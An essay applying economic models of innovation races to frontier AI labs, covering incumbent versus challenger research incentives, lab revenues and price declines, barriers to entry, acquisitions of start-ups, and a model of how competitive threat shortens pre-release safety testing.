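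Gayle (2001), in *Market Structure and Product Innovation*, separates the two forces in a similar model. The "profit incentive" is the leader's profit after winning minus its current profit. The "competitive threat" is its profit after winning minus its profit after losing, and it matters more when the challenger's success rate is higher. Gilbert reports that, with plausible numbers, the leader can invest at more than twice the challenger's rate in some small advances.

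In Gayle's own model, which concerns new products, who invests more depends on how the new product affects sales of the old one. The newcomer tends to invest more if the two are substitutes, and the established firms tend to if they are complements. Gayle's example of substitutes is IBM, which by some accounts held back personal computers in the 1980s to protect its mainframes and lost ground to Compaq. The example of complements is Microsoft, whose applications and operating systems help to sell each other. Gayle calls these examples casual observations, and they are not tests of the model.

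### One advance after another

In the single race discussed so far, the winner keeps its prize forever. *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Reinganum 1985) models a sequence of advances in which each winner leads only until someone makes the next one. Every advance is drastic, and the current leader competes with the challengers to make the next. As in the single race, the leader invests less than each challenger, so one of them soon replaces it. With one challenger, the leader has a less than even chance of keeping its lead at each advance and a less than one-in-eight chance of keeping it through three. With five challengers, it has a more than five-in-six chance of losing its lead at the first advance.

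Reinganum presents this as a formal version of Schumpeter's "creative destruction", in which monopolies are temporary because new products and methods keep replacing them. Vickers was less impressed, because most of the results would also hold in a single race. The main exception is the result that leadership is worth more when fewer advances remain. It relies on a technical assumption, stated in a footnote, which guarantees that the leader does some research.

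To test how much this matters, Vickers considered an endless sequence in which every advance brings its owner the same profit. The leader then does no research, because winning the next advance would leave it where it is. Suppose, as before, that each leader earns 2,025 a year and research at rate *h* costs 25,000*h*² a year. A single challenger works at a rate of about 0.134 and takes over after 7.5 years on average. With five challengers, each works at a rate of about 0.077, because leadership won't last as long. Together, they still replace the leader sooner, after about 2.6 years on average.

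In this version, the leader does no research whether or not it faces challengers, so the threat of entry affects only how long it stays in the lead. A threat can speed up the leader's research only if the leader could earn more than it does now. In Reinganum's original sequence, as Gilbert describes it, each advance is more valuable than the last, so the leader does have something to gain.

### The 1984 exchange

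In 1983, Reinganum attributed the disagreement with Gilbert and Newbery to certainty, arguing that if the advance is radical enough, the ranking of the two firms depends on whether research involves luck. Gilbert and Newbery replied in March 1984 that Reinganum had also changed other assumptions. In particular, the firms in Reinganum's model choose their research at the same time, while the leader in their own model could commit first. Their reply included the case mentioned earlier, in which the challenger wins more often even without luck. They also objected that Reinganum had not allowed free entry into the research contest and had assumed that larger research efforts become harder to manage.

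They defended the assumption that the leader moves first by pointing out that it is already in the market. Reinganum's reply (1984), also titled *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly*, argued that the challenger could equally well move first, since the leader may not know the challenger exists until it invests. Vickers concludes that the assumptions about luck and the order of moves both matter, and doubts that the objections about entry and management were entirely fair.

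How much luck matters also depends on whether the firms share it. Reinganum assumes that the firms' chances of success are independent, but two labs that scale up the same training method may succeed or fail together. Vickers shows that a race with perfectly shared luck is in many ways like a race without luck, because spending again decides who finishes first. As firms' luck becomes more closely linked, fewer of them stay in the race, and those that remain work harder only under some conditions. Gilbert and Newbery's model may therefore suit firms pursuing the same idea, while Reinganum's may suit firms pursuing different ones.

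Twenty years later, Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* found that when the leader commits first in a race that involves luck, the outcome depends on whether the number of challengers is fixed.

If the number of challengers is fixed, a leader that moves first does less research than it would if all the firms moved at the same time. Challengers do more research when the leader does more, so the leader holds back to slow them down and keep its existing profit for longer. In the example with one challenger, the leader would commit to a rate of about 0.26 instead of 0.283, and the challenger would respond with 0.289. The leader's rate would still be well above the secure rate of 0.174.

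Free entry changes this. Suppose that joining the race costs 2,000 and that challengers keep joining until they expect no profit. If everyone moves at once, the leader drops out, since winning adds less to its income than to a challenger's, and the threat has stopped its research altogether. If the leader commits first, it chooses a rate of 0.405, above the 0.365 of each challenger. Any research it leaves undone, a new challenger will do, so holding back can no longer prolong its old profit. The replacement effect disappears, and the leader works at more than twice its secure rate. (Like Etro, this calculation ignores the fact that firms come in whole numbers.)

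Gilbert and Newbery had picked out two important assumptions, free entry and a first move for the leader. In Etro's model, neither alone puts the leader ahead in a race for a drastic advance, but together they do. The leader must also be able to commit before challengers decide whether to join, for example by building laboratories or hiring researchers. Etro thinks this is realistic in some markets but not all, and that only evidence can show which.

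## How the size and visibility of the lead change the leader's effort

In Reinganum's and Loury's models, past research brings a firm no closer to success, so no firm is ever ahead. In a 1983 model by Fudenberg and colleagues, progress builds on past research. They found that a follower may give up even when the lead is tiny, and a leader whose rivals have given up has no reason to hurry.

### Why a month's head start can end the race

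In their simplest model, a firm's success rate rises with the time it has spent on the research, and money cannot speed this up. Suppose the prize is worth 100, research costs 20 a year, and each year of experience adds 0.1 to a firm's success rate (this example ignores interest). A firm working alone would, on average, succeed after about four years, spend 79 and gain 21. If two firms started together and both persisted, one would succeed after 2.8 years on average. Each firm would win half the time, for an average prize of 50, but would spend 56 on average, so the market can support only one firm.

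Now suppose one firm starts a month earlier. The follower would still win 49% of the time if both persisted, but it drops out at once. Both firms lose money early on, when success is unlikely, but their prospects improve as they gain experience. Just under four months after it starts, the leader can expect to break even on the rest of the race even if the follower never leaves, and from then on it will not quit. The follower would need about six weeks more to reach the same position, so it would have to quit first. The leader can foresee this, so it won't quit the day before, or the day before that, and so on back to the start. The follower therefore cannot outlast the leader, and every month it stayed would cost more than it could expect to gain.

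This argument holds only if the market cannot support both firms. If two AI labs could each expect to profit by staying, neither would have to leave. The labs' present losses don't show whether the market can support both, because in this model even a firm that will do well loses money at first. The argument also requires that the follower cannot overtake the leader in experience. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that stays in front by blocking the wind of the boats behind. The boat can do this without extra sail, as long as it can respond if another boat tries to pass.

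The opening section described a lab with a funded newcomer a year behind it. If the newcomer could never catch up and the market had room for only one firm, the newcomer should give up, and the lab would be as secure as the one with no followers. Investors who fund such newcomers presumably expect that the market has room for several firms, that the leader will buy the newcomer, or that the newcomer can jump ahead.

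### Research in stages

A follower can jump ahead if research proceeds in stages and each stage depends partly on luck. Suppose a firm must first make a preliminary discovery and then turn it into a product worth 100. The success rate is 0.5 a year in both stages, and research costs 15 a year in the first stage and 30 in the second. If two firms both kept going until one finished, each would expect to lose 2.5, so the market again has room for only one.

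Even so, both firms compete in the first stage. Once one finishes it, the other would have two stages left and its rival only one. The firm that is behind would expect to lose 5 by continuing, so it quits, and the winner's position is worth 40. The first stage is therefore a race for a prize of 40, and each firm can expect to gain 5 by entering. A firm that starts late is as likely to win this stage as one that starts early.

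If experience also helps in the first stage, the follower may quit immediately, compete until a certain date, or stay throughout. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the follower's reward for finishing the first stage first can shrink over time, because an inexperienced leader would quit when overtaken but an experienced one would carry on.

A newcomer that is a year behind the leader in building today's kind of AI model might be just as far along in the search for a different method. If so, the leader has a reason to hurry, even though the newcomer would almost certainly lose a contest to improve the current method.

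### Seeing a rival's progress late

Followers can also stay in the race because firms learn of each other's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues model research as a series of steps. In each period a firm takes zero, one or two steps, and taking two costs more than twice as much as taking one. Each firm knows how many steps the other had completed by the end of the last period, but not how many it is taking now. The first firm to complete all the steps wins the prize. If both finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins.

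Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 4, and two steps in the same period cost 15. A firm with no rivals would take one step at a time. The table shows what happens when the leader has three steps left.

| Follower's position | Leader's pace | Follower's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Two steps | Two steps |
| One step behind | Two steps with 57% probability, otherwise one | Quits with 85% probability, otherwise two steps |
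| Two or more steps behind | One step | Quits |

A leader one step ahead has to vary its pace unpredictably. The follower would quit if it knew the leader would always take two steps, and the money spent on the extra speed would be wasted. But if the leader always took one step, the follower would draw level before the leader noticed. Once the leader is two steps ahead, the follower cannot catch up within a single period, so it quits and the leader slows to the pace of a monopolist.

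Firms that are level with six steps left finish in three periods instead of six. Together they spend 90 competing for a prize of 100, whereas a lone firm would spend 24.

The length of a period represents the delay before a firm sees its rival's progress, and one step is the progress a firm makes in that time at its cheaper pace. A follower therefore competes only if its lag, measured in months of work at that pace, is no longer than the delay. For example, a follower six months behind may still compete if rivals learn of each other's work six months late, but it quits if the delay falls to three months. If there is no delay, firms race only when they are level.

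A bigger prize does not change the effort of a leader two steps ahead. But if the prize in the example doubles, a leader one step ahead takes two steps with 82% probability instead of 57%. The enormous perceived value of advanced AI could therefore make a close race much faster without speeding up a lab that is far ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues warn against taking the follower's weakness too literally, since a firm slightly behind could still expect a profit if discovery were uncertain enough and the delay long enough.

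### Effort at different distances

Whether a firm is ahead depends on more than how much research it has done. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model two firms that take turns investing and may differ in how much they value the prize, how patient they are and how good they are at research. Usually one firm can outdo any effort that would be worthwhile for the other, so the weaker firm gives up and the stronger one proceeds as if it were alone. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage of the race, if at all.

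Vickers works out an example in which progress rises less than proportionally with spending. If progress rises with the square root of spending, and the firms are equally patient, a firm that values the prize an eighth more than its rival can start 6% further from the finish and still make the rival give up. The leader had an advantage of an eighth in the earlier example, where a method cut the unit cost to 40.

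An incumbent that cares only about stopping its challenger has a further advantage. The challenger must pay for all the remaining research, so the prize is worth less to it when the finish is far away, while the incumbent only has to be willing to block each attempt. Vickers shows that such an incumbent can deter a challenger that is closer to the finish, better at research and more strongly motivated. Once the challenger gives up, the incumbent has no reason to finish the research.

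These models leave out luck, and adding it makes a follower's retreat less abrupt. In a second model from Vickers's thesis, the first firm to get a given number of stages ahead wins, as in a tug-of-war. The table gives each firm's effort as a percentage of its effort when the firms are level.

| Leader's advantage | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Chance that the leader completes the next stage |
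|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| One stage | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Two stages | 50 | 12.5 | 80% |
| Three stages | 12.5 | 1.6 | 89% |

In the model, the follower reduces its effort first. The leader slows only when it is two stages ahead, and it always works harder than the follower. The model exaggerates how much the leader slows because it has no interest rate, so a firm with no rival could wait forever without losing anything.

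Few real contests are a tug-of-war, so Vickers also calculated how hard competitors work in a race with a fixed finish after three stages. For a prize of 1, a competitor with one stage left works at a rate of 0.67 if its rival also has one stage left, 0.38 if the rival has two, and 0.17 if the rival has three. When the rival has two stages left, the competitor with one left wins about 80% of the time. Being close to a rival can raise a leader's effort more than being close to the finish. A leader with two stages left and a rival one stage behind works at 0.31, nearly twice the 0.17 of a leader with one stage left and a rival two stages behind.

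In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) find that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, also find that both firms work harder if the follower catches up. In a laboratory version of the race, Kassab and Xie (2025) observed the greatest effort when players were level.

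The three evenly matched labs in the opening section should therefore be going about as fast as the prize justifies, and a fourth firm that is far behind should not make them go faster. Gilbert draws this conclusion for races in which the leader can guarantee its victory, and it seems roughly right in the tug-of-war even with some luck.

The pattern has exceptions. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski that Gilbert describes, accumulated knowledge keeps producing discoveries even after a firm cuts its spending, so a leader can do less research while its follower works harder to catch up. In *Leadership cycles in a quality ladder model of endogenous growth* (Denicolò and Zanchettin, 2012), new leaders do much of the research at first, then do less and eventually lose their place.

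A leader may also work harder as its lead grows. Steinmetz (2008), in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, finds this in a model where past research leaves no lasting knowledge, because the leader is trying to escape future competition. When the firms do accumulate knowledge, the leader reduces its effort. In *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (Piazza and Zheng, 2019), catching up costs more the further behind a follower is, so leaders innovate until followers stop trying. A leader close to driving its rivals out of the race may work harder than one that is level with them, and may relax only after they have gone.

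### Escaping a level race

Level firms have another reason to innovate if competition leaves them little profit. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models industries with two firms that are either level or one step apart. The leader earns a profit, the follower earns nothing, and level firms earn something in between. Fiercer competition lowers the profit of level firms but not the leader's, so level firms gain more by pulling ahead, which is called the escape-competition effect. Fiercer competition also discourages a follower, because catching up would earn it only the reduced profit of a level firm.

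The next table shows an example in which the leader earns 0.25 a year and a follower can catch up by copying, at a rate of 0.2, without doing any research. The follower's rate includes this copying.

| Profit of each level firm, as a share of the leader's | Success rate of each level firm | Success rate of a follower | Share of time level | Advances per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.47 | 41% | 0.555 |
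| 30% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 33% | 0.566 |
| 0% | 0.53 | 0.37 | 26% | 0.554 |

Fiercer competition raises each level firm's success rate by 58% from the top row to the bottom. But firms also spend less time level, because they pull ahead sooner and followers take longer to catch up. The industry's total rate therefore rises and then falls, forming the inverted U. In this example the total barely changes, although the effect on each kind of firm is large. With other numbers, innovation can rise throughout or fall throughout.

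Aghion, Bloom and colleagues found the same shape in the patents of 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. They measured competition by profit margins, which do not show whether firms feared newcomers. Their model also cannot show how a threat affects a leader, because they assume that whenever the leader innovates, the follower learns the leader's previous technology. The leader therefore gains nothing by innovating and never does.

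The escape effect applies best to the three labs that are level with each other. If they compete harder on price, each has more to gain from a model clearly better than its rivals'. The fourth firm, which has money but no product, does not yet reduce their profits, so it gives them no extra reason to pull ahead. For the lab that leads a newcomer by a year, this economic model assumes the leader's effort rather than deriving it.

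### A pool of newcomers

In the cases so far, the threat to the leader ends when the follower quits. It may not end if another firm is always ready to enter. In Etro's model with free entry, a leader that can commit before the others does more research than any newcomer, because holding back would not prolong its current profit.

Newcomers put in less effort than the leader because a newcomer that wins gives up its place in the race. Free entry makes that place worth exactly what it cost to join. A newcomer therefore raises its effort only until the marginal cost equals the prize minus the entry cost, while the leader continues until the marginal cost equals the whole prize.

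Etro finds the same ranking for smaller advances and for research that firms pay for upfront. If entry is cheap, the leader also aims for more valuable advances than the newcomers do. Etro concludes that persistent leadership may be a sign of open competition, while frequent changes of leader suggest barriers to entry. If the leader cannot commit first, the opposite is true. The rapid turnover at the AI frontier is therefore consistent with either easy or difficult entry.

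The leader's commitment works only if newcomers can see it and the leader cannot reverse it. An AI lab can sign long contracts for chips, and its rivals can see a data center going up. But the lab can later use the same chips to serve customers instead of training new models, so the contract commits it to computing power more than to research. Etro also notes that if a newcomer commits first, the established leader stops its research, and that a leader may invest less than newcomers when its current profits are large and joining is expensive, as it is at the AI frontier.

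Kiedaisch (2015), in *Intellectual Property Rights in a Quality-Ladder Model with Persistent Leadership*, finds that how leaders respond to the threat of entry can depend on whether newcomers must pay to catch up. If newcomers can start from the frontier, leaders that move first do all the research themselves to keep them out, and do more of it when entry is more attractive. If newcomers must first pay to reach the frontier, then under some simplifying assumptions leaders can keep them out without doing any research, because a newcomer has little reason to pay to catch up if the leader can start racing as soon as the newcomer gets there.

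A leading lab with one newcomer a year behind should worry more if that newcomer is the first of many, but only if catching up is cheap. Open-weight models and published methods make it cheaper. A lab that nobody else has the money or staff to follow faces no pool of potential entrants, so Etro's result gives it no reason to speed up.

### When labs hide their best models

An unreleased model creates the kind of delay that Fudenberg and colleagues describe. Rivals can test a lab's public model on the day it comes out, but they may not learn for months what its internal models can do.

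Hiding a large lead can prolong a race. Suppose one lab is eight months ahead in a market with room for only one lab. If its rivals could see this within a month, they would give up and the leader could slow down. If they didn't find out for a year, they might keep racing, and the leader would have to as well. A lab with a large lead therefore has a reason to show it, for example by publishing the test scores of a model that it isn't ready to sell.

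Hiding a small lead, or a recent recovery, might instead prevent a race. A lab that believes it is three stages ahead in the tug-of-war makes an eighth of the effort it would make if level, even if a rival has secretly caught up. But this requires the lab to be wrong about its rival, and in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, nobody is wrong for longer than one period. Labs that know their rivals keep unreleased models will probably assume that the gap is smaller than it looks and hurry anyway. Secrecy is therefore more likely to prolong a race than to prevent one, unless rivals don't suspect it.

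Hiding a method has a different effect from hiding progress. If newcomers must rediscover the method, they have to spend more to catch up, and in Kiedaisch's model this higher cost allows a leader to reduce its effort. A leader that wanted its rivals to give up would publish its scores but keep its methods secret.

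## Whether an AI leader has profits to protect and can keep challengers out

The replacement effect holds a leader back only if its next product would displace profits it already earns. Preemption is profitable only if reaching an advance first keeps others from using it, as a patent does in Gilbert and Newbery's model. Frontier AI partly meets the first condition and barely meets the second, though AI that does its own research could change that.

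### The income a new model displaces

OpenAI seems to have no profits to protect. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic is closer to breaking even. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, after an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before. Anthropic attributed the loss to a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations and to computing power bought under short-term contracts, which costs it much more than long-term capacity. The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some.

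The profit in Reinganum's model is what the existing product earns before research costs, so a lab can have large profits to protect even while it runs an operating loss. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter. Even if all of that had gone on serving customers, about $7 billion of revenue would have remained for staff, cloud partners and everything else, so Anthropic probably has a substantial income to protect.

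That income might not last long if Anthropic released nothing new. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, by 66% a quarter, and slows to 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that labs may briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology remove it. If a model's profit also fell by 66% a quarter, the model would earn half its lifetime profit in its first two months.

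Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier ones that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the listed price of the same model falls by only about 10% a year, while quality-adjusted prices fall by about half. The table applies three of these rates to the leader in the earlier example, which earned 400 a year from its old method. At 10% interest, that income would be worth 4,000 if it lasted forever. The calculation assumes that profit falls at the same rate as price.

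| Measure | Fall per year | Value of the old profit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed price of the same model (Zhu) | 10% | 2,000 |
| Price adjusted for quality (Zhu) | 52% | 480 |
| Lowest cost of a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 92% | 150 |

The OECD's own price index supports the middle row. It fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. The listed price is probably the least reliable measure, because a seller can keep an old model's price unchanged while its customers move to a better model.

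Profit need not fall when prices do, since costs fall too and cheaper models attract more use. Zhu finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens (the units of text that labs charge for) on each one. Anthropic's accounts also show a much smaller loss from price cuts than a 13-fold fall in price would suggest. Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts cost the company about $600 million between the second and third quarters, while its total revenue rose by more than $5 billion.

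How much profit a new model displaces also depends on how often the lab releases models. After a year, the old model would keep 8% of its profit at the fastest rate of decline in the table and 48% at the middle rate. After two months, it would keep 65% or 89%. A lab that releases models often therefore replaces substantial income, although it might have lost much of that income to a rival's release anyway.

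Rivalry is the main reason the old profit disappears. Better technology alone would not take that profit from a secure leader, which could keep the savings. In the earlier example of a drastic advance, the threatened leader's success rate was 0.283. It would have been 0.295, the same as its challenger's, if competition had already eliminated the leader's old profit. The replacement effect therefore makes little difference to a threatened leader's pace, at least when the old profit is small compared with the prize.

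But falling prices also reduce the profits from the new method. If those profits fell 13-fold a year too, each firm's rate would drop from 0.295 to about 0.014. The labs have not slowed down like this, presumably because better models keep attracting new buyers and new uses. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year after the third quarter of 2025, when it was $1.4 billion.

### Google's older business

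Google has much more profit to protect. Its services division, which depends mainly on advertising, made an operating profit of about $121 billion in 2024, according to the accounts of its parent, Alphabet. A chatbot that answers a question directly may replace a page of search results with ads. Google's advertising income does not lose most of its value each time another lab releases a better model, so the replacement effect should be far stronger for Google than for a lab that sells only AI.

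Such a business should slow a firm much more while the firm is secure than after a challenger arrives, as in the earlier example with a larger old profit. Google's hurried response to ChatGPT fits this pattern. The effect would be weaker if Google could sell as much advertising beside AI answers as beside search results, because the new product would then bring in the same kind of income as the old one.

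### Possible substitutes for a patent

A lab can patent a particular method but not a level of capability, so if being first shuts others out, the barrier must be something other than a patent. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, describe three possible barriers: data from users, AI that speeds up AI research, and switching costs. Their model assumes that the first firm to release gains a larger market share, so it can't show how large that advantage is in practice. Control of chips and staff is a fourth possible barrier.

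**User data.** Users supply prompts, corrections and preferences. Training on these can improve a model, which attracts more users. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that this loop has lost its importance since late 2024, when labs turned to reinforcement learning. This method trains a model on problems with checkable answers, and progress depends on how well engineers can build the training environment.

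The late-2026 rankings suggest that data from more users hasn't given OpenAI a better model. ChatGPT leads among consumers, yet OpenAI's best public model is only level with Anthropic's. Data may matter more in specialized work, as Choi and colleagues point out. Anthropic leads in sales to businesses, and its Claude Fable 5.1 beat GPT-6 Astra at software engineering. But programmers may have chosen Anthropic because its models were already good at code.

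**Switching costs.** Once a company has built a model into its software, or an AI agent has learned an employee's habits, moving to another supplier takes time and money. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, argues that a benchmark lead loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs last. Its main example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which has 54% of the business market for AI coding and runs inside customers' systems for testing and releasing software.

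Customers nevertheless seem to respond to price and quality within months. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly growth then slowed from 144% to 47%, while OpenAI's rose from 18% to almost 50% after it released new models and made what Dina calls aggressive price cuts. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's IPO prospectus, attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with others.

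MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for tokens and a smaller part from subscriptions. Charging by use makes it easier for customers to send some of their work elsewhere. However, these figures may understate loyalty, because in a market growing this fast, much of the change could come from new customers who weren't leaving another provider.

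A lab with better internal models can use them to build the next ones sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It places "closing the loop", the point when agents build and train new models themselves, in the future without giving a date. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's researchers did not think AI had reached that point. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gives a better than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

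Such a loop does not necessarily lengthen the leader's head start in time. Suppose two labs are three months apart and each improves by 10 points a year on some scale, so the leader is 2.5 points ahead. Once a lab's AI reaches a certain level, its research goes four times as fast. The leader gets there first and improves at four times the follower's speed for three months, which widens the gap to 10 points. The follower then speeds up too and reaches every later level three months after the leader, so the lead is four times as large in points but still three months long.

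The faster research would make the lead last longer only if it also brought the leader something else, such as money for more chips or methods that others can't copy. So far it hasn't visibly done so, since the record has passed between labs every three or four months.

If chips are scarce, a challenger can't get the ones a leader has under contract. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure. A start-up can't come close to that. The $1.1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence raised would cover about ten days of Anthropic's current spending on compute.

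A leader has less reason to hurry when development costs its challengers more, so expensive compute weakens the threat from newcomers.

Control of chips does little to keep out other large firms. The OECD cites a forecast that the five largest American technology companies will put $660 billion into capital expenditure in 2026. The supply of chips is also growing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the specialized AI chips (TPUs) shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters. Even a leader can run short of computing power, as Anthropic's reliance on costly short-term capacity shows. Researchers are even harder to keep than chips, and Anthropic's founders themselves came from OpenAI.

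### Fast followers

Imitation works against all four advantages. Goldstein and Salib argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive but matching it six months later is cheap. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the Chinese company DeepSeek soon matched with its v3. Each further gain in capability takes a much larger increase in computing power, so a lab that settles for a slightly less capable model saves a lot of money. Over time, better algorithms also make any given level of capability cheaper to reach.

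A follower can also train its model on a rival model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. Distillation requires access to the rival's model, so a leader has a reason to keep its best model private or restrict who can use it. A leader that fears imitation may therefore delay releasing a model even if it does the research quickly.

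Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, and concluded that a lab would struggle to hold a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. Customers can also divide their work among suppliers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that some companies are looking at cheaper models and choosing more carefully which to use for each task.

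The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks open models are less of a threat than they appear, because the frontier labs' own models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). By the time a follower offers last year's capability at a low price, the leader may be selling it cheaply too. That protects the leader's sales, but only because the leader has kept improving its models.

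At the present speed of copying, imitation seems to give AI labs more reason to hurry, because it reduces the profit from standing still by more than it reduces the profit from advancing. A lab that stopped improving would soon be competing with free products, while being ahead is still lucrative. Customers paid Anthropic $17 billion in a single quarter although free models were only about four months behind the frontier. Faster imitation could in principle weaken the incentive to innovate, as in the opening example where challengers copied a lab's better model within weeks, but Anthropic's revenue suggests that AI has not reached that point.

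### Buying a challenger

A leader that can't exclude its challengers might buy them. Salant's objection to Gilbert and Newbery was that firms could trade a finished invention instead of racing for it. The best-known AI deals have mostly involved people rather than finished inventions.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of the three founders of Inflection, a start-up that trained its own large models, and most of its staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a license to the models. Britain's competition authority decided that the hiring counted as a merger but cleared it that September because it found that Inflection was not a strong competitor. In August 2024 Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left to found Character.AI, along with some of their researchers. The *Wall Street Journal* put the cost at $2.7 billion. Character.AI then stopped trying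 to build frontier language models, and Shazeer became one of the leaders of Google's work on Gemini.

These deals are closer to the case in Gilbert and Newbery's reply to Salant, in which the leader buys the challenger's means of doing research and uses them itself. Each deal removed an independent developer and strengthened the buyer. But neither Microsoft nor Google clearly had the best model at the time, so they may have been trying to catch up more than to protect a lead.

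Challengers can also refuse to be bought. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with no product. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever turned the offer down, and Meta instead hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross.

A leading lab could afford to buy a newcomer such as Ineffable, whose $5.1 billion valuation is about half of what Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. Nolan reports that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. But buying one newcomer at that price would encourage others to start up in the hope of a similar offer. A leading lab also could not buy its strongest challengers, because Google is not for sale and competition authorities would be unlikely to let OpenAI and Anthropic merge. A leading lab may therefore be able to buy a small newcomer instead of racing against it, but it could not do the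 same with another frontier lab.

### The closest theoretical case

The frontier labs most resemble the neck-and-neck firms that Aghion, Bloom and colleagues modelled. A lab earns little by standing still and a lot by taking the lead, but only briefly, because followers soon catch up. Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent is a poor match because no lab can keep challengers out by winning one advance.

Reinganum's model of successive drastic advances fits the rapid turnover of leading AI labs, but it predicts that the current leader will do less research than its challengers. There is some evidence against that prediction. Anthropic leads in revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. But the spending figures include the cost of serving customers, so they do not show which lab is increasing its research faster.

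On this reading, a newcomer without much compute adds little to the pressure on a leading lab unless it has found a better method. Google differs somewhat from the other leaders because its advertising business would give it a reason to slow down if the pressure eased.

Automated AI research could bring the market closer to the preemption models. A lab could use its best model to make further advances without releasing it, which would keep rivals from distilling it. A lead of a few months might then amount to a drastic advance. Followers who saw that they had no chance of catching up might quit, as in the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, and the leader could then slow down.

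According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, closing the loop is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Companies have to warn investors of many risks in a prospectus, so this is weaker evidence than a change in Anthropic's behavior would be.

The supply of chips could still limit automated research, since agents need computing power to test their ideas. In that case the lab with the most computing power might overtake the one that automated first, and followers with enough chips would have good reason to stay in the race. But while labs are level, those that expect a decisive advantage from automating first have more reason to hurry than today's profits alone would give them.

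## When a threatened leader shortens safety testing

A lab that has rushed its research can still test the finished model slowly. Testing delays sales and may let a challenger release first, but it makes the lab less likely to sell a dangerous model and suffer the consequences. The threat of being overtaken therefore shortens testing, unless it also gives the lab more to lose from a bad release.

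### A rule for when to stop

A lab that cares only about its own profit should keep testing until the loss it expects another month of testing to prevent equals the profit it would forgo that month plus the expected cost of being overtaken. The example that follows uses hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw. Undetected flaws fall at a continuous rate of 50% a month, so after *T* months of testing the chance that a flaw remains is 0.2e^(−0.5*T*). The lab can fix whatever it finds at no cost, but a flaw that reaches customers costs it $10 billion. Another month of testing then avoids an expected loss of

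0.5 × 10 × 0.2e^(−0.5*T*) = e^(−0.5*T*) billion dollars.

If delay costs $0.1 billion a month in profit, the lab stops testing after ln(10)/0.5, or about 4.6 months, when the remaining risk is 2%. If a challenger also has a 20% chance each month of taking $1 billion from the lab by releasing first, delay costs $0.3 billion a month. The lab then stops testing after 2.4 months and accepts a risk of 6%.

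| Situation | Cost of delay per month | Testing period | Risk at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | $0.1 billion | 4.6 months | 2% |
| Threat | $0.3 billion | 2.4 months | 6% |
| No threat, detection twice as fast | $0.1 billion | 3.0 months | 1% |
| Threat, detection twice as fast | $0.3 billion | 1.9 months | 3% |

With better tests, the lab can stop a third sooner and still release a safer model. A shorter testing period is therefore not in itself evidence of less safety. But the threat triples the risk at either speed of detection, because the rule comes down to

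risk at release = monthly cost of delay ÷ (lab's own loss × detection rate).

The chance of a flaw at release does not depend on the initial 20%. If the initial chance were 40%, the lab would test for six months instead of 4.6 and still release when the chance fell to 2%.

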